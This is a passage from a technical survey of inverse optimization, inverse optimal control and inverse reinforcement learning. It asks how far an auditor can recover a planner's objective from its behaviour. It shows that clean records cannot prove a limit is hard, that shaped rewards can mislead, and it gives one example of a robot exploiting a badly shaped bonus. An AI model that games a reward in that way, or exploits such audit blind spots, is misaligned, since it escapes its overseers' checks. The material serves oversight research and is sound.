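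Curved costs make the objective easier to recover. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) point out in *Deciding When to Decide* that if a system minimises ½qz² − θz with q known and no constraints, it chooses z = θ/q, so a single decision gives θ exactly. But a constraint can hide θ again. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) use a system that minimises (x − θ)², where θ is between 0 and 2. Without constraints, it chooses x = θ. If x can't exceed 1 and the auditor sees x = 1, θ could be anything from 1 to 2, because the limit hides how much further the system would have gone. Aswani and colleagues then add a known outside influence u, so that the system minimises (x − θ − u)² under the same limit. When u is −1, the system chooses θ − 1, which never exceeds the limit, so the auditor can recover θ.

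### Ties and redundant terms

An objective on the boundary of a decision's normal cone makes that decision optimal but doesn't predict it, because other decisions are equally good. With c = (2, 1), the factory's original plan has a value of 4, but so does making two batches of the first product and none of the second, and so does every plan in between. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a decision is the only best one exactly when the objective lies strictly inside its normal cone.

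A real planner's optimizer would break the tie through some detail of its algorithm, such as its starting point. An auditor could then see perfectly regular behavior that no cost function explains. The zero objective is the extreme case because it makes all options tie.

Redundant cost terms cause a different kind of ambiguity. Suppose a delivery robot's planner adds a points to the cost of a route for each second of travel and b points for each metre, and the robot has always moved at exactly 1 metre per second. Every route then takes as many seconds as it has metres, so an auditor can recover only the sum a + b from the robot's record. The general requirement is a rank condition. Zheng and colleagues show that, for a quadratic cost when no constraint limits the decision, the weights are recoverable if the terms' effects on the decision are linearly independent, meaning no term's effect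 is a linear combination of the others'.

The ambiguity matters only when the shortest route is not also the fastest. If a new corridor lets the robot travel at 2 metres per second, it may have to choose between 60 metres at the old speed, which takes 60 seconds, and 80 metres at the new speed, which takes 40. The robot will take the new corridor if it minimises only time and the old one if it minimises only distance.

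An auditor also can't infer a term's weight from decisions if the term never varied between the options. If no available route ever came near a person, a penalty for hitting people added zero to every option, so the record would look the same whether the penalty's weight was enormous or nil. This is a problem for safety audits, because the terms an auditor most wants to know about are often the ones that never vary in ordinary operation.

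### Noisy decisions

So far, the recorded decisions have been exactly optimal. In practice, sensors misread, people act carelessly, and the assumed form of the cost function is never quite right, so usually no θ makes every recorded decision optimal. The auditor has to choose the θ that fits best, and how the method measures fit matters a great deal.

Aswani and colleagues separate two things that a good method might achieve as records accumulate. Its predictions could become as good as the assumed form of cost function allows, or its estimate could approach the true θ. The second is harder. They propose choosing the θ whose predicted decisions lie closest to the recorded ones in average squared distance, and they prove that this estimate converges to the true value under three main conditions:

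1. Each recorded decision is an optimal decision under one true θ, plus independent noise that averages zero.
2. Any other θ would lead to different decisions for some inputs that actually occur.
3. Ties have probability zero.

They also assume a convex problem, bounded sets of decisions and parameters, and some slack in the constraints. The factory fails the second condition, because c = (1.9, 1) and c = (1, 1.9) lead to the same decision on every day in the record.

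Meeting these conditions is not enough if the method measures fit in the wrong way. In a counterexample by Aswani and colleagues, a system minimises x² − (θ + u)x with x between 0 and 10. The true θ is 10, and the known input u is 0 or 20, each half the time. When u is 0, the system chooses 5. When u is 20, the minimum would be at 15 without the limit on x, so the system chooses 10. Measurement noise then adds or subtracts 1, so the recorded decisions are 4 or 6 in the first case and 9 or 11 in the second.

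The paper's own method recovers the correct value, because the records average 5 when u is 0, which fits only θ = 10. Two established methods score each θ by how badly the recorded decisions violate its optimality conditions. With unlimited data, one settles at about 9.84 and the other at about 6.59. They err because they treat a reading of 9 when u is 20 as if the system had chosen to stop short of the limit, which would be optimal only if θ were far below 10. Such readings pull the estimate down, and collecting more of them makes the auditor more confident in the wrong number.

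Aswani and colleagues also tried all three methods on real decisions, the thermostat settings that occupants chose in a building on the Berkeley campus. Their model has two unknowns: the weight that people put on saving energy, and the temperature they find comfortable relative to the weather. After learning from 1,000 settings, their method predicted 14,500 others with an average squared error of about 1.3, compared with 2.2 for both older methods. It was more accurate after learning from 10 settings than the older methods were after 1,000. All the settings came from a single thermostat, so the test is fair for familiar conditions but weak for new ones. The method also takes a lot of computation. The underlying problem is NP-hard, and the version they used here, which tries parameter values on a grid, is practical for up to about five unknowns.

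The first of the three conditions fails when a record mixes several objectives. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, describe a case where everyone wants both x₁ and x₂ to be small, but some people care more about x₁ and others about x₂. The allowed decisions form a triangle, and each group chooses points along a different edge. An analyst who treats the differences as noise averages the decisions and gets a point inside the triangle, which only the zero objective explains, under which all decisions are equally good. If the analyst requires a point on the boundary, the nearest one is on the third edge, and the only objective that explains it is to make x₁ and x₂ as large as possible, the opposite of what everyone wants.

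A planner could produce a record like this on its own if a component changes its weights from task to task, as the configurator does in LeCun's design. The auditor would then need to sort the decisions by task before fitting anything.

### Learning the decision without the objective

Because the objective often cannot be recovered, Ahmadi and colleagues estimate the decision instead. They study noisy observations of one decision-maker who repeatedly faces the same problem. Older methods estimate a separate optimal decision for each observation, so the calculation grows with the number of observations. Ahmadi and colleagues estimate one optimal decision for all the observations, then report it with the full set of objectives that would explain it.

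With squared error, the method needs only the average of the observations, and it finds the optimal decision closest to that average. On average, this decision is at most 2σ/√K from the true one, where K is the number of observations and σ measures the size of the noise. After 10,000 observations, that bound is 2% of σ. An extra step rounds the estimate to a nearby corner and finds the true corner and its full cone with a probability that approaches one. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the method took about 8 milliseconds, while a standard exact formulation ran out of time at 100 observations.

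With this method, an auditor who has unreliable production figures for the factory could still establish that the planner makes 4/3 of each product and that c₁/c₂ lies between 1/2 and 2. The auditor could then predict tomorrow's production as long as the factory stays the same. The auditor still couldn't predict production after the storage cut, because the method removes the noise but not the ambiguity about the objective. The result is a reasonable starting point for questions about new situations, but calling it a recovered goal would be misleading.

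### Answering a question from the whole set

As with the cooler in the heatwave, the auditor can answer some of those questions without pinning down the objective. After the storage cut, the auditor can't predict which product the factory will make, but can be certain that it will make two batches in total, because every objective in the compatible set leads it to fill the store. If instead both machines ran for 5 hours a day with no storage limit, every objective strictly inside the set would lead to 5/3 batches of each product.

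Zheng and colleagues turn this into a formal audit. They take a decision that was optimal when it was made, under an objective whose form is known but whose weights are not, and ask whether it is still good enough now that conditions have changed. For each set of weights that would have made the decision optimal, they calculate its loss, which is how much worse it is than the best decision available today. If the highest possible loss is within a tolerance set in advance, the old decision is adequate. If the lowest is above the tolerance, the decision should be replaced. If the tolerance falls between the two, the audit is inconclusive.

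The test case has six possible decisions and three unknown weights, and the compatible set covers 40.6% of all possible weightings. The tolerance is 0.005, or 2% of the old decision's original cost.

| Change in conditions | Possible loss from keeping the old decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Costs vary more, with the same averages | 0 | Keep it |
| The old decision costs 25% more | 0 to 0.088 | No answer |
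| The old decision costs 95% more | 0.084 to 0.335 | Replace it |
| A rival costs 29% less | 0 to 0.099 | No answer |
| A rival costs 76% less | 0.127 to 0.267 | Replace it |

An audit can reach a clear verdict despite a wide range, as long as the whole range falls on one side of the tolerance. The widest range, 0.084 to 0.335, occurs in one such case. If the range crosses the tolerance, more data about current conditions won't help, so the auditor needs new evidence about the weights, such as a decision the same system made under different circumstances.

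Zheng and colleagues also audited a real decision, the Atlanta Police Department's division of the city into six patrol zones, in force from December 2011 to March 2019. They assumed that the planners had tried to even out a mixture of response times and workload across the zones, and inferred the mixture from the plan. Their test first raised an alarm in June 2016, whereas a standard test for changed conditions raised one at every check. Separate research found that differences in workload between zones grew by 18% in 2017, and the 2019 replacement plan cut the imbalance by 43%. The evidence is one alarm in one city, and the method depends on the assumed form of the objective being right. Still, an objective inferred from a single decision gave a useful warning about conditions the planners hadn't faced when they drew the zones.

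### Guardrails and prices

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the constraints. This is a strong assumption and may be the most important one for safety, because a constraint and a penalty can lead to exactly the same action.

A warehouse vehicle might choose its speed x with a target of 2 metres per second. One version minimises (x − 2)² with a hard limit of x ≤ 1, so it drives at 1. Another has no limit but adds a penalty of 2 points for each metre per second. It minimises (x − 2)² + 2x and also drives at 1, so the record doesn't show which version is which. If an urgent order then raises the target to 5, the version with the hard limit still drives at 1, but the version with the penalty drives at 4.

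The KKT conditions show why the two versions looked alike. At the limit, the first version's multiplier is 2, the same as the penalty in the second version. Any constraint can look like a penalty equal to its multiplier, as long as the situation stays the same. When the target rises to 5, the multiplier rises to 8. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty that rises as much as needed to keep the system within the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty stays fixed and the system eventually accepts it and exceeds the limit.

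Testing the vehicle at a target of 5 would expose this penalty, but not every penalty. Suppose a third version is penalised 10 points for each metre per second above 1 and nothing below. It drives at 1 when the target is 2 or 5, just as it would with a hard limit, but at 3 when the target is 8. Behaviour alone can show that a penalty outweighs the benefit of exceeding the limit in the situations tested, but it can't show that the limit is hard. An auditor who infers a hard limit from a clean record is guessing what the system will do when the benefit of exceeding it is larger.

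Estimating the objective and the constraints together can also bring back the trivial answers. Chan and colleagues note that, for linear problems, researchers generally estimate one and take the other as given. In an example from *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018), a method that estimated both was supposed to adjust a constraint until the observed decision lay on its boundary. Instead, it set all of the constraint's coefficients to zero, which erased the constraint and made the cost zero as well. This solution met every formal condition but explained nothing about the decision.

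Researchers who want to learn constraints from behaviour therefore usually assume that they know the cost function. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) explain in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that if a constraint might instead be a penalty, it is unclear whether a robot made a movement to avoid the penalty or to lower its ordinary cost, and whatever the learner infers is unlikely to carry over to tasks with other cost functions.

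An observer who knows what cost a robot minimises can use its routes to infer the rules it follows. Suppose a robot minimises distance and takes a 14-metre route between two points 10 metres apart. Every shorter route that the robot was physically able to take must break some unknown rule, or the robot would have taken it. Chou and colleagues generate many such lower-cost routes and search for a forbidden region that touches all of them and none of the routes the robot did take. If the robot's objective might also include a cost for crossing carpet, this inference fails, because the detour could be the lowest-cost route.

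Later versions handle the remaining ambiguity by checking every rule that fits the data. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) lets a user ask about any location. The answer is "guaranteed safe" or "guaranteed unsafe" only if all of these rules agree, and "unsure" otherwise. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes the assumption about the cost function, so the learner has to know its form but not its weights. The learner can use the KKT conditions to recover the weights and constraints together.

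These guarantees hold only if the true constraint belongs to the family of shapes the learner searches, such as unions of at most five boxes. The 2019 paper acknowledges that data alone can't establish how many boxes are enough, because there may always be another forbidden region that none of the recorded routes would have entered even if it were allowed.

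## Recovering the cost function of a controller

The factory plan and the patrol map were single decisions. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state from which it chooses the next one. Inverse optimal control is inverse optimization for such systems. Its most precise results are for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller for a system with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no constraints. The room planner is an LQR. Few real planners are this simple, but for an LQR we can work out exactly which cost functions explain the behaviour, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to noise or a poor model.

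### The linear-quadratic regulator

Suppose the room planner looks ahead forever. The total future cost from a temperature error of x is then p x², where the number p is called the value weight. The planner chooses u to minimise

q x² + r u² + p (x + u)².

The first two terms are the cost of the current step, and the last is the cost of everything after it. The best action is u = −p/(p + r) times x. Putting this action back into the formula gives a total that must itself equal p x², so

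p = q + rp/(p + r).

This is the Riccati equation for the room. With q = r = 1 it becomes p² = p + 1, so the value weight is 1.618 and the rule is u = −0.618 x. If the room is 10 degrees too warm, the system cools it by 6.18 degrees, and the total future cost is 161.8. The weights for finite horizons approach 1.618 quickly. Starting from a terminal weight of 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation gives 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. The second of these, 1.6, is the weight for a two-step plan, which is why the plan in the first room example cost 160.

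In larger systems, x and u are lists of numbers, the dynamics are x' = Ax + Bu, and the cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where A, B, Q and R are matrices. For a state made of two numbers, xᵀQx is shorthand for Q₁₁x₁² + 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ + Q₂₂x₂². The value weight becomes a matrix P, and the Riccati equation becomes

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(BᵀPB + R)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The rule is u = −Kx, where the gain K is (BᵀPB + R)⁻¹BᵀPA. An outsider who records enough states and actions can calculate K directly, so the inverse problem is to find the Q and R that produce a given K.

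### Kalman's question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which quadratic costs, if any, make a given control law optimal for a linear system with a single control variable.

For the room, the Riccati equation can be solved backwards. If the rule is u = −k x, then

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

A k of 0.618 gives q/r = 1, which is correct. The rule u = −1.2x also works as a controller. From 10 degrees too warm, it cools the room by 12 degrees, which leaves it 2 degrees too cold, then 0.4 too warm, and so on until the room settles. But the formula gives q/r = −7.2, so the rule isn't optimal for any q ≥ 0 and r > 0. A planner with this kind of cost never overshoots, because it could get equally close to the target with less energy. Here, cooling by 8 degrees instead of 12 would have left the room 2 degrees too warm, which is no worse, now or later, than 2 degrees too cold.

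An auditor can therefore discover that the hypothesis "this system minimises discomfort plus energy use" is false, but only because the form of the cost is restricted. If the cost may also contain a product of temperature x and action u, then (u + 1.2x)² is allowed, and the rule u = −1.2x always keeps it at zero. A similar cost can be constructed for every linear rule. Such a cost only restates what the system does, so an auditor who finds one learns nothing about the system's goals.

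The answer also depends on how the auditor models time. If the cooler adjusts continuously instead of in steps, it cannot overshoot, and u = −1.2 x is optimal for q = 1.44 r. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, a short letter on single-input rules, gives a criterion for optimality in the stepwise case and discusses how it differs from the continuous one.

### Two costs, one controller

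When a suitable cost does exist, there are often many. Take a vehicle on a straight track, with x₁ its position relative to a target and x₂ its velocity. At each step the position changes by the velocity, and the action changes the velocity:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = (0, 1), so x₁' = x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = x₂ + u.

Let R = 1, so effort costs u², and compare two costs on the state:

Q = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which means x₁² + x₂²

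Q' = [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which means x₁² − x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂²

The Riccati equation gives the same rule for Q and Q', roughly u = −0.42x₁ − 1.24x₂, even though the two costs look like different goals. Q penalises distance and speed separately. Q' halves the penalty on speed, and its middle term lowers the cost whenever the vehicle is moving away from the target. Two metres past the target, Q assigns a cost of 5 whether the vehicle is moving outwards or back at 1 metre per step, while Q' assigns 2.5 to moving outwards and 6.5 to moving back. Someone who read only Q' might well conclude that the vehicle is meant to move away from its target.

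The two costs differ at each step by 0.5(x₁² − x₁'²), where x₁' is the next position. (Substituting x₁ + x₂ for x₁' gives −x₁x₂ − 0.5x₂², which is what Q' adds to Q.) Over a whole run, each intermediate position appears in the sum twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving half the square of the starting position minus half the square of the final one. The last term shrinks to zero as the vehicle settles on its target. Q' therefore adds the same amount to the total cost of every plan that reaches the target, so the ranking of those plans doesn't change.

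This is a case of potential shaping, which applies to rewards generally. It is hard to spot here because the current action can affect the next velocity but not the next position. The added term therefore depends only on the current state, and it can be included in Q, where it looks like any other preference.

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give the exact condition when R is known. Two state costs produce the same controller if and only if the matrices P that solve their Riccati equations differ by some ΔP with

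BᵀΔP = 0 and AᵀΔPA − ΔP + ΔQ = 0,

where ΔQ is the difference between the costs. The first equation requires a quantity whose next value the current action can't influence. If a system has as many independent inputs as state variables, there is no such quantity and Q is unique, which is why the room's rule revealed q/r exactly. If it has fewer inputs, and Q puts a positive cost on every state except zero, then Q is never unique. Machines that push or turn things usually fall into this category, because a motor changes speeds directly and positions only through them.

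For the vehicle, the condition leaves exactly the costs

x₁² − 2c x₁x₂ + (1 − c) x₂²

with c between about −1.62 and 0.62. (Beyond those limits, some states would have a negative cost.) The weight on velocity can therefore be anything from 0.38 to 2.62. It can also appear from nowhere: in an example by Zhang and Ringh with essentially the same vehicle, a cost on position alone gives the same controller as a cost that also penalises velocity.

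Zhang and Ringh argue that knowing a controller's gain is enough to predict its behaviour. From noisy recordings, they estimate a cost whose gain converges to the true gain as the number of recordings grows, even if the cost itself is wrong. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) also accepts any cost that reproduces the expert's gain. An auditor can use such a cost to predict behaviour as long as the vehicle stays the same.

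Suppose engineers make the vehicle act half as often, so that it travels for two time units between actions and A becomes [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. The cancelling term would now have to contain x₁ + 2x₂, but Q' still contains the old version, so Q and Q' no longer predict the same actions. From rest, 10 metres from the target, the vehicle accelerates towards it by 3.19 under Q and by 3.09 under Q'. That gap is only 3%, but predictions across the whole compatible set range from 3.06 to 3.67. Costs that gave identical predictions under the original timing now give predictions that differ by up to a fifth.

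Each value of c gives a different gain at the new time step, so recordings at both time steps would rule out all but one cost function.

### Deadlines and terminal costs

A deadline can distinguish Q from Q' without any change to the vehicle. If the run ends after a fixed number of steps, the cancellation leaves half the square of the final position. Q' subtracts this term, so finishing far from the target lowers the cost. With no terminal cost, the last action is zero under both Q and Q' because nothing after it adds to the cost. One step earlier, the vehicle cancels half its velocity under Q, but under Q' it accelerates away from the target by a third of its distance from the target.

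Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that a deadline always settles the matter under these conditions:

- R is known (they set it to the identity matrix) and there is no terminal cost.
- The inputs can eventually steer the system to any state, and none of them is redundant.
- A is invertible, as it is for any continuous linear system sampled at intervals.
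- The run covers at least n + 2 time points, where n is the number of state variables.

The gains used at all steps of the run then determine Q uniquely. For the vehicle, four time points are enough.

That result assumes the observer knows the gains. An observer working from recorded runs needs enough variety in the states, and Zhang and colleagues give a test for this. For M runs of N time points and m inputs, the test requires M(N − 2)m to be at least n(n + 1)/2, the number of independent entries in Q. It also requires a certain matrix built from the recorded states to have full rank. A single run of the vehicle with five time points can pass. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a record that fails it may still determine Q.

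*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows that the ambiguity returns if the terminal cost is unknown and the system has fewer inputs than state variables. Any cancelling term added to Q leaves a remainder at the deadline, which an adjustment to the terminal cost can absorb. The cost is unique again if the terminal cost is a known multiple of Q and the data meet conditions that an observer can compute. Under those conditions, the observer can also recover A and B, because the gain changes as the deadline approaches.

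When the terminal cost is a trained critic, as in LeCun's design, it probably isn't a known multiple of the running cost, so an outsider can't rely on deadlines to tell Q from Q'.

The cost function is harder to recover when the system's dynamics are also unknown. In *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) consider an observer who sees only noisy states of a system with an infinite horizon. The observer can recover A − BK, the combined effect of the system and its controller, but not A, B, Q and R separately. In the room example, the observer would see the temperature error shrink to 38.2% of its value at each step. A planner with q = r could cause this, but so could a draughty room with the cooler switched off. Geadah and colleagues find that recordings of some of the actions help, as does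 a finite horizon.

### When only the first action is visible

An MPC system replans before it reaches the end of its horizon, so it never executes the planned actions near the end that would help reveal its cost function. Jin and colleagues work out what an observer can infer from the actions that an LQR does execute when it replans this way.

The observer knows A, B and the horizon, and sees K pairs of a state and the action taken there. Besides Q and R, the cost may have linear terms, which can shift the planner's target state away from zero or penalize actions in one direction more than in the other. The diagonal entries of R must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the cost. The first action of a plan from state x is Mx + b, where the matrix M and the vector b depend on the cost and the horizon.

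With n state variables and m inputs, M and b together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so an observer can't recover a cost with more unknown coefficients than that, however long they watch. K observations supply Km numbers, so the number of unknowns can't exceed Km either. If the cost has no linear terms, b is zero and the first limit drops to mn. The vehicle has two state variables and one input, so its rule contains two numbers, which aren't enough to recover the three independent entries of Q. Linear terms can help because b then carries extra information, but only if they don't add too many unknowns of their own.

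Passing the count does not guarantee recovery, so Jin and colleagues also give an exact test. For each observation, the test treats the unseen actions in the plan as unknowns and requires the whole plan to be optimal. These conditions form a system of polynomial equations in the cost coefficients and the unseen actions. If the system has finitely many solutions, software can list them, and the objective is identifiable exactly when they contain only one admissible cost. If it has infinitely many, a continuous range of costs fits every observation in the record.

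An auditor can sometimes predict a controller's behaviour without fully knowing its objective. Suppose an auditor knows the room planner's q and r, but not its target temperature or whether an energy tariff makes cooling cheaper than heating. Each unknown shifts every action by a constant amount. The auditor can work out the total shift from a single observation, and then predict the first action at every temperature. But the auditor cannot determine from any number of further observations how much of the shift comes from the target and how much from the tariff.

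When the quadratic terms are unknown, which states' actions can be predicted depends on the affine hull of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is the plane through them. Because the rule has the form Mx + b, any cost that matches the actions at the observed states also matches the true planner's actions everywhere in the hull, so a new observation inside the hull can't rule out any more costs. Without linear terms, the same holds for the span of the observed states, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. For the vehicle, two observations are then enough to predict the action in every state, as long as neither observed state is a multiple of the other, and every later observation is redundant.

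Under this guarantee, records from within a metre of the target would be enough to determine the vehicle's action a kilometre away. This holds only because an LQR has no constraints. A real motor would hit its limit well short of that distance.

Outside the hull, the error in the predicted action is at most

‖M − M*‖ × (distance from the hull),

where M* is the true planner's matrix, M is the matrix that the inferred cost implies, and the first factor measures the gap between them. Suppose a warehouse vehicle can move in two dimensions, but all the records show it driving straight along one aisle. Its sideways states are outside the hull, and the possible error grows in proportion to how far sideways it goes. The auditor doesn't know M*, so in practice would have to use the largest gap between any two costs in the compatible set.

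Inside the hull, a linear rule fitted to the recorded actions would predict equally well, so the auditor does not yet have a reason to infer an objective. An objective becomes useful when something other than the state changes, and Jin and colleagues test this by changing the planning horizon. They simulated a system with a position-like and a velocity-like variable and a horizon of 10, and recorded eight state–action pairs from a single run. Only Q was unknown. They then used three methods to predict first actions at 1,000 new states for planners with horizons of 4 and 2. The first method inferred a cost function while accounting for replanning. The second, ordinary finite-horizon inverse LQR, treated the eight actions as a single plan carried out in full. The third fitted a rule directly to the actions, without a cost function. In the noisy version, the recorded actions had random errors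 of about 5%.

| Method | Horizon 4, exact data | Horizon 2, exact data | Horizon 4, noisy data | Horizon 2, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost inferred with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Cost inferred from a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Rule fitted directly | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

The numbers are mean errors in the predicted action. An inferred cost predicts actions clearly better than a fitted rule, because the auditor can rerun the planner with the new horizon. But even the best method makes errors with exact data. Q has three unknown entries, but the controller's rule has only two numbers, so by the paper's count Q is not identifiable, and the method returned a cost that fits the record but is not the true one. Its advantage over the single-plan method also nearly disappears with noise. The results come from one short run of one simulated system,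 and the slightly smaller errors with noisy data suggest that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

To use any of these methods, an auditor must know the observed planner's horizon. In the room example, a planner with q = r and an infinite horizon follows the rule u = −0.618 x, but so does a planner that looks one step ahead with q = 1.618 r. An auditor who assumes the wrong horizon will recover the wrong weights, even from perfect data.

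*Control Input Inference of Mobile Agents under Unknown Objective* (Qu, He et al., 2023) shows how an outsider might estimate the horizon too. An observer tries to predict the movements of a robot heading for an unknown target. The observer pushes the robot off course, lets it replan, and estimates the target as the point where the old and new paths would cross if extended. It then infers the weights on effort from complete recorded runs and searches for the horizon that best reproduces the current path. In a simulation with the target at (6, 8), the estimate was (6.063, 8.086). The method relies on strong assumptions, including roughly straight paths and a cost that contains only effort and the final distance from the target. If the cost also included speed along the way, the observer would need a richer model.

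### Limits on the action

Real planners have constraints, which the LQR results leave out. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (Yu and Wang, 2026) allows upper and lower limits on each control (box constraints). The cost is a weighted sum of known convex terms plus a penalty on effort, and the observer tries to recover the weights from a whole finite run.

They show that if the best trajectory changes smoothly with the weights, and every small change in the weights has a first-order effect on what the observer records, then no other weights close to the true ones produce the same trajectory, though weights further away might. A related condition requires the mismatch with exact data to grow at least quadratically as the weights move away from the true ones. When this condition holds, small measurement noise causes an error in the nearby estimate that is at most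 proportional to the noise.

Smoothness can fail because a small change in the weights may move a control onto or off its limit. First-order effects can also vanish, as they did for the weak cooler that ran at its limit throughout the heatwave.

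## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The vehicle's two costs, Q and Q', looked like different goals but gave the same controller. This ambiguity is not limited to quadratic costs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies it for rewards of any shape and for systems whose actions have uncertain results, and IRL researchers have catalogued the changes to a reward that behaviour does not reveal. An auditor can use that catalogue to work out how far a recovered objective might be from the true one. The catalogue also shows how a written objective can be completely accurate and still mislead its reader.

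### Rewards in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and the action a. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step. Higher numbers are better, so a planner's cost is a reward with its sign flipped. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the total for a run is

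R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total.

Suppose a hospital robot starts at A and can reach a ward through one of two one-way corridors, B and C. It loses 2 points for entering B, which is crowded, and 1 point for entering C. It gains 20 points for reaching the ward, which ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the route through C is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 and the route through B is worth 16, so the robot takes C.

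*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. As with single decisions, a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the system takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. The assumption still allows a reward of 1 for any action the system takes in a given state and 0 for any other, which only restates the policy.

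### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a family of changes that is much harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

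As with the vehicle's two costs, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless run the first term shrinks to zero, and if the run ends in a terminal state, the definition requires the potential there to be zero. The total discounted reward of every run from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever actions the system takes.

Let Φ be 10 in corridor B and 0 everywhere else. Entering B now gains an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, and moving on from B loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and it cancels the gain exactly. (Waiting in B would not help, because each step spent there loses 1 point.)

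Under R', the robot earns 7 points for entering B in the hospital instead of losing 2, and it still loses 1 for entering C. It still takes C, although anyone reading R' would expect it to head for the crowded corridor. The move from B to the ward now earns only 10, so the route through B is worth 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16, as before.

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a learning system towards its goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that don't have this form. Suppose the engineers gave the robot 9 points for entering B but forgot to deduct 10 for leaving. If the robot could turn back, it could earn about 37 points by shuttling between A and B forever without making the delivery. Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every MDP.

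The cancellation works only if the planner counts the whole run, as the vehicle's deadline showed. A planner that looked only one step ahead would compare 7 points for B with −1 for C and go into B.

### Redistribution and other hidden changes

Suppose the robot can squeeze past a patient, and that it bumps into the patient one time in a hundred. The trip ends either way. The engineers' reward is 1 for a clean pass and −99 for a bump, so squeezing past is worth 0.99 − 0.99 = 0 on average. A reward of −1 for a clean pass and +99 for a bump also averages 0. If a detour is worth 0.5 under both rewards, the robot takes the detour in both cases, and no record of its decisions can show whether its reward function penalises bumps or rewards them.

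Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution for moving reward between the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. It also allows any reward for transitions that can't happen.

Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the planner costs g(x, u) described earlier. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that earlier analyses assumed such rewards and so missed part of the ambiguity. An auditor who makes the same assumption gets a smaller set of compatible rewards, but that set may exclude the true reward if the true reward also depends on the next state.

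An even larger family of reward changes leaves a strictly optimal system's behaviour the same, because that behaviour depends only on which actions are best in each state. Any reward R in this family can be constructed by choosing a new value Ψ(s) for each state, then setting R so that the expected value of R + γΨ(s') equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is lower for every other action. It can be lower by any amount, so the penalty for entering B could be 2 points or 2,000.

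If the auditor sees only the robot's runs, and not what it would do in other states, the rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained. They only have to be low enough that, combined with the reward for getting there, the trip isn't worthwhile.

### What imperfect choices reveal

Systems that sometimes choose worse actions can reveal more about their rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

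exp(β × advantage),

where the advantage is the action's expected total minus that of the best action, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1, a robot of this kind would take C about 73% of the time, because C is better by 1 point. If C were better by 10 points, the robot would take B only about once in 22,000 trips. The auditor can therefore work out the size of the gap from the frequencies, whereas a strictly optimal robot would take C every time in both cases.

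A maximum causal entropy agent also chooses at random, but for a different reason. It maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, and it takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains hidden in each case, even with unlimited data:

| What the auditor observes | Changes to the reward that remain hidden |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions of a strictly optimal agent, in every state | Any change that preserves the set of optimal actions, including shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
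| The action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| The action probabilities of a maximum causal entropy agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every possible complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions |

In the middle two rows, the auditor can determine the reward's scale only if β is known, because doubling the reward and halving β would leave the behaviour the same. The results in these rows also hold only if the agent's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. Most planners search for the single best plan, so they belong in the first row, where the ambiguity is largest.

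Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every state-action reward that explains a maximum causal entropy policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s'))

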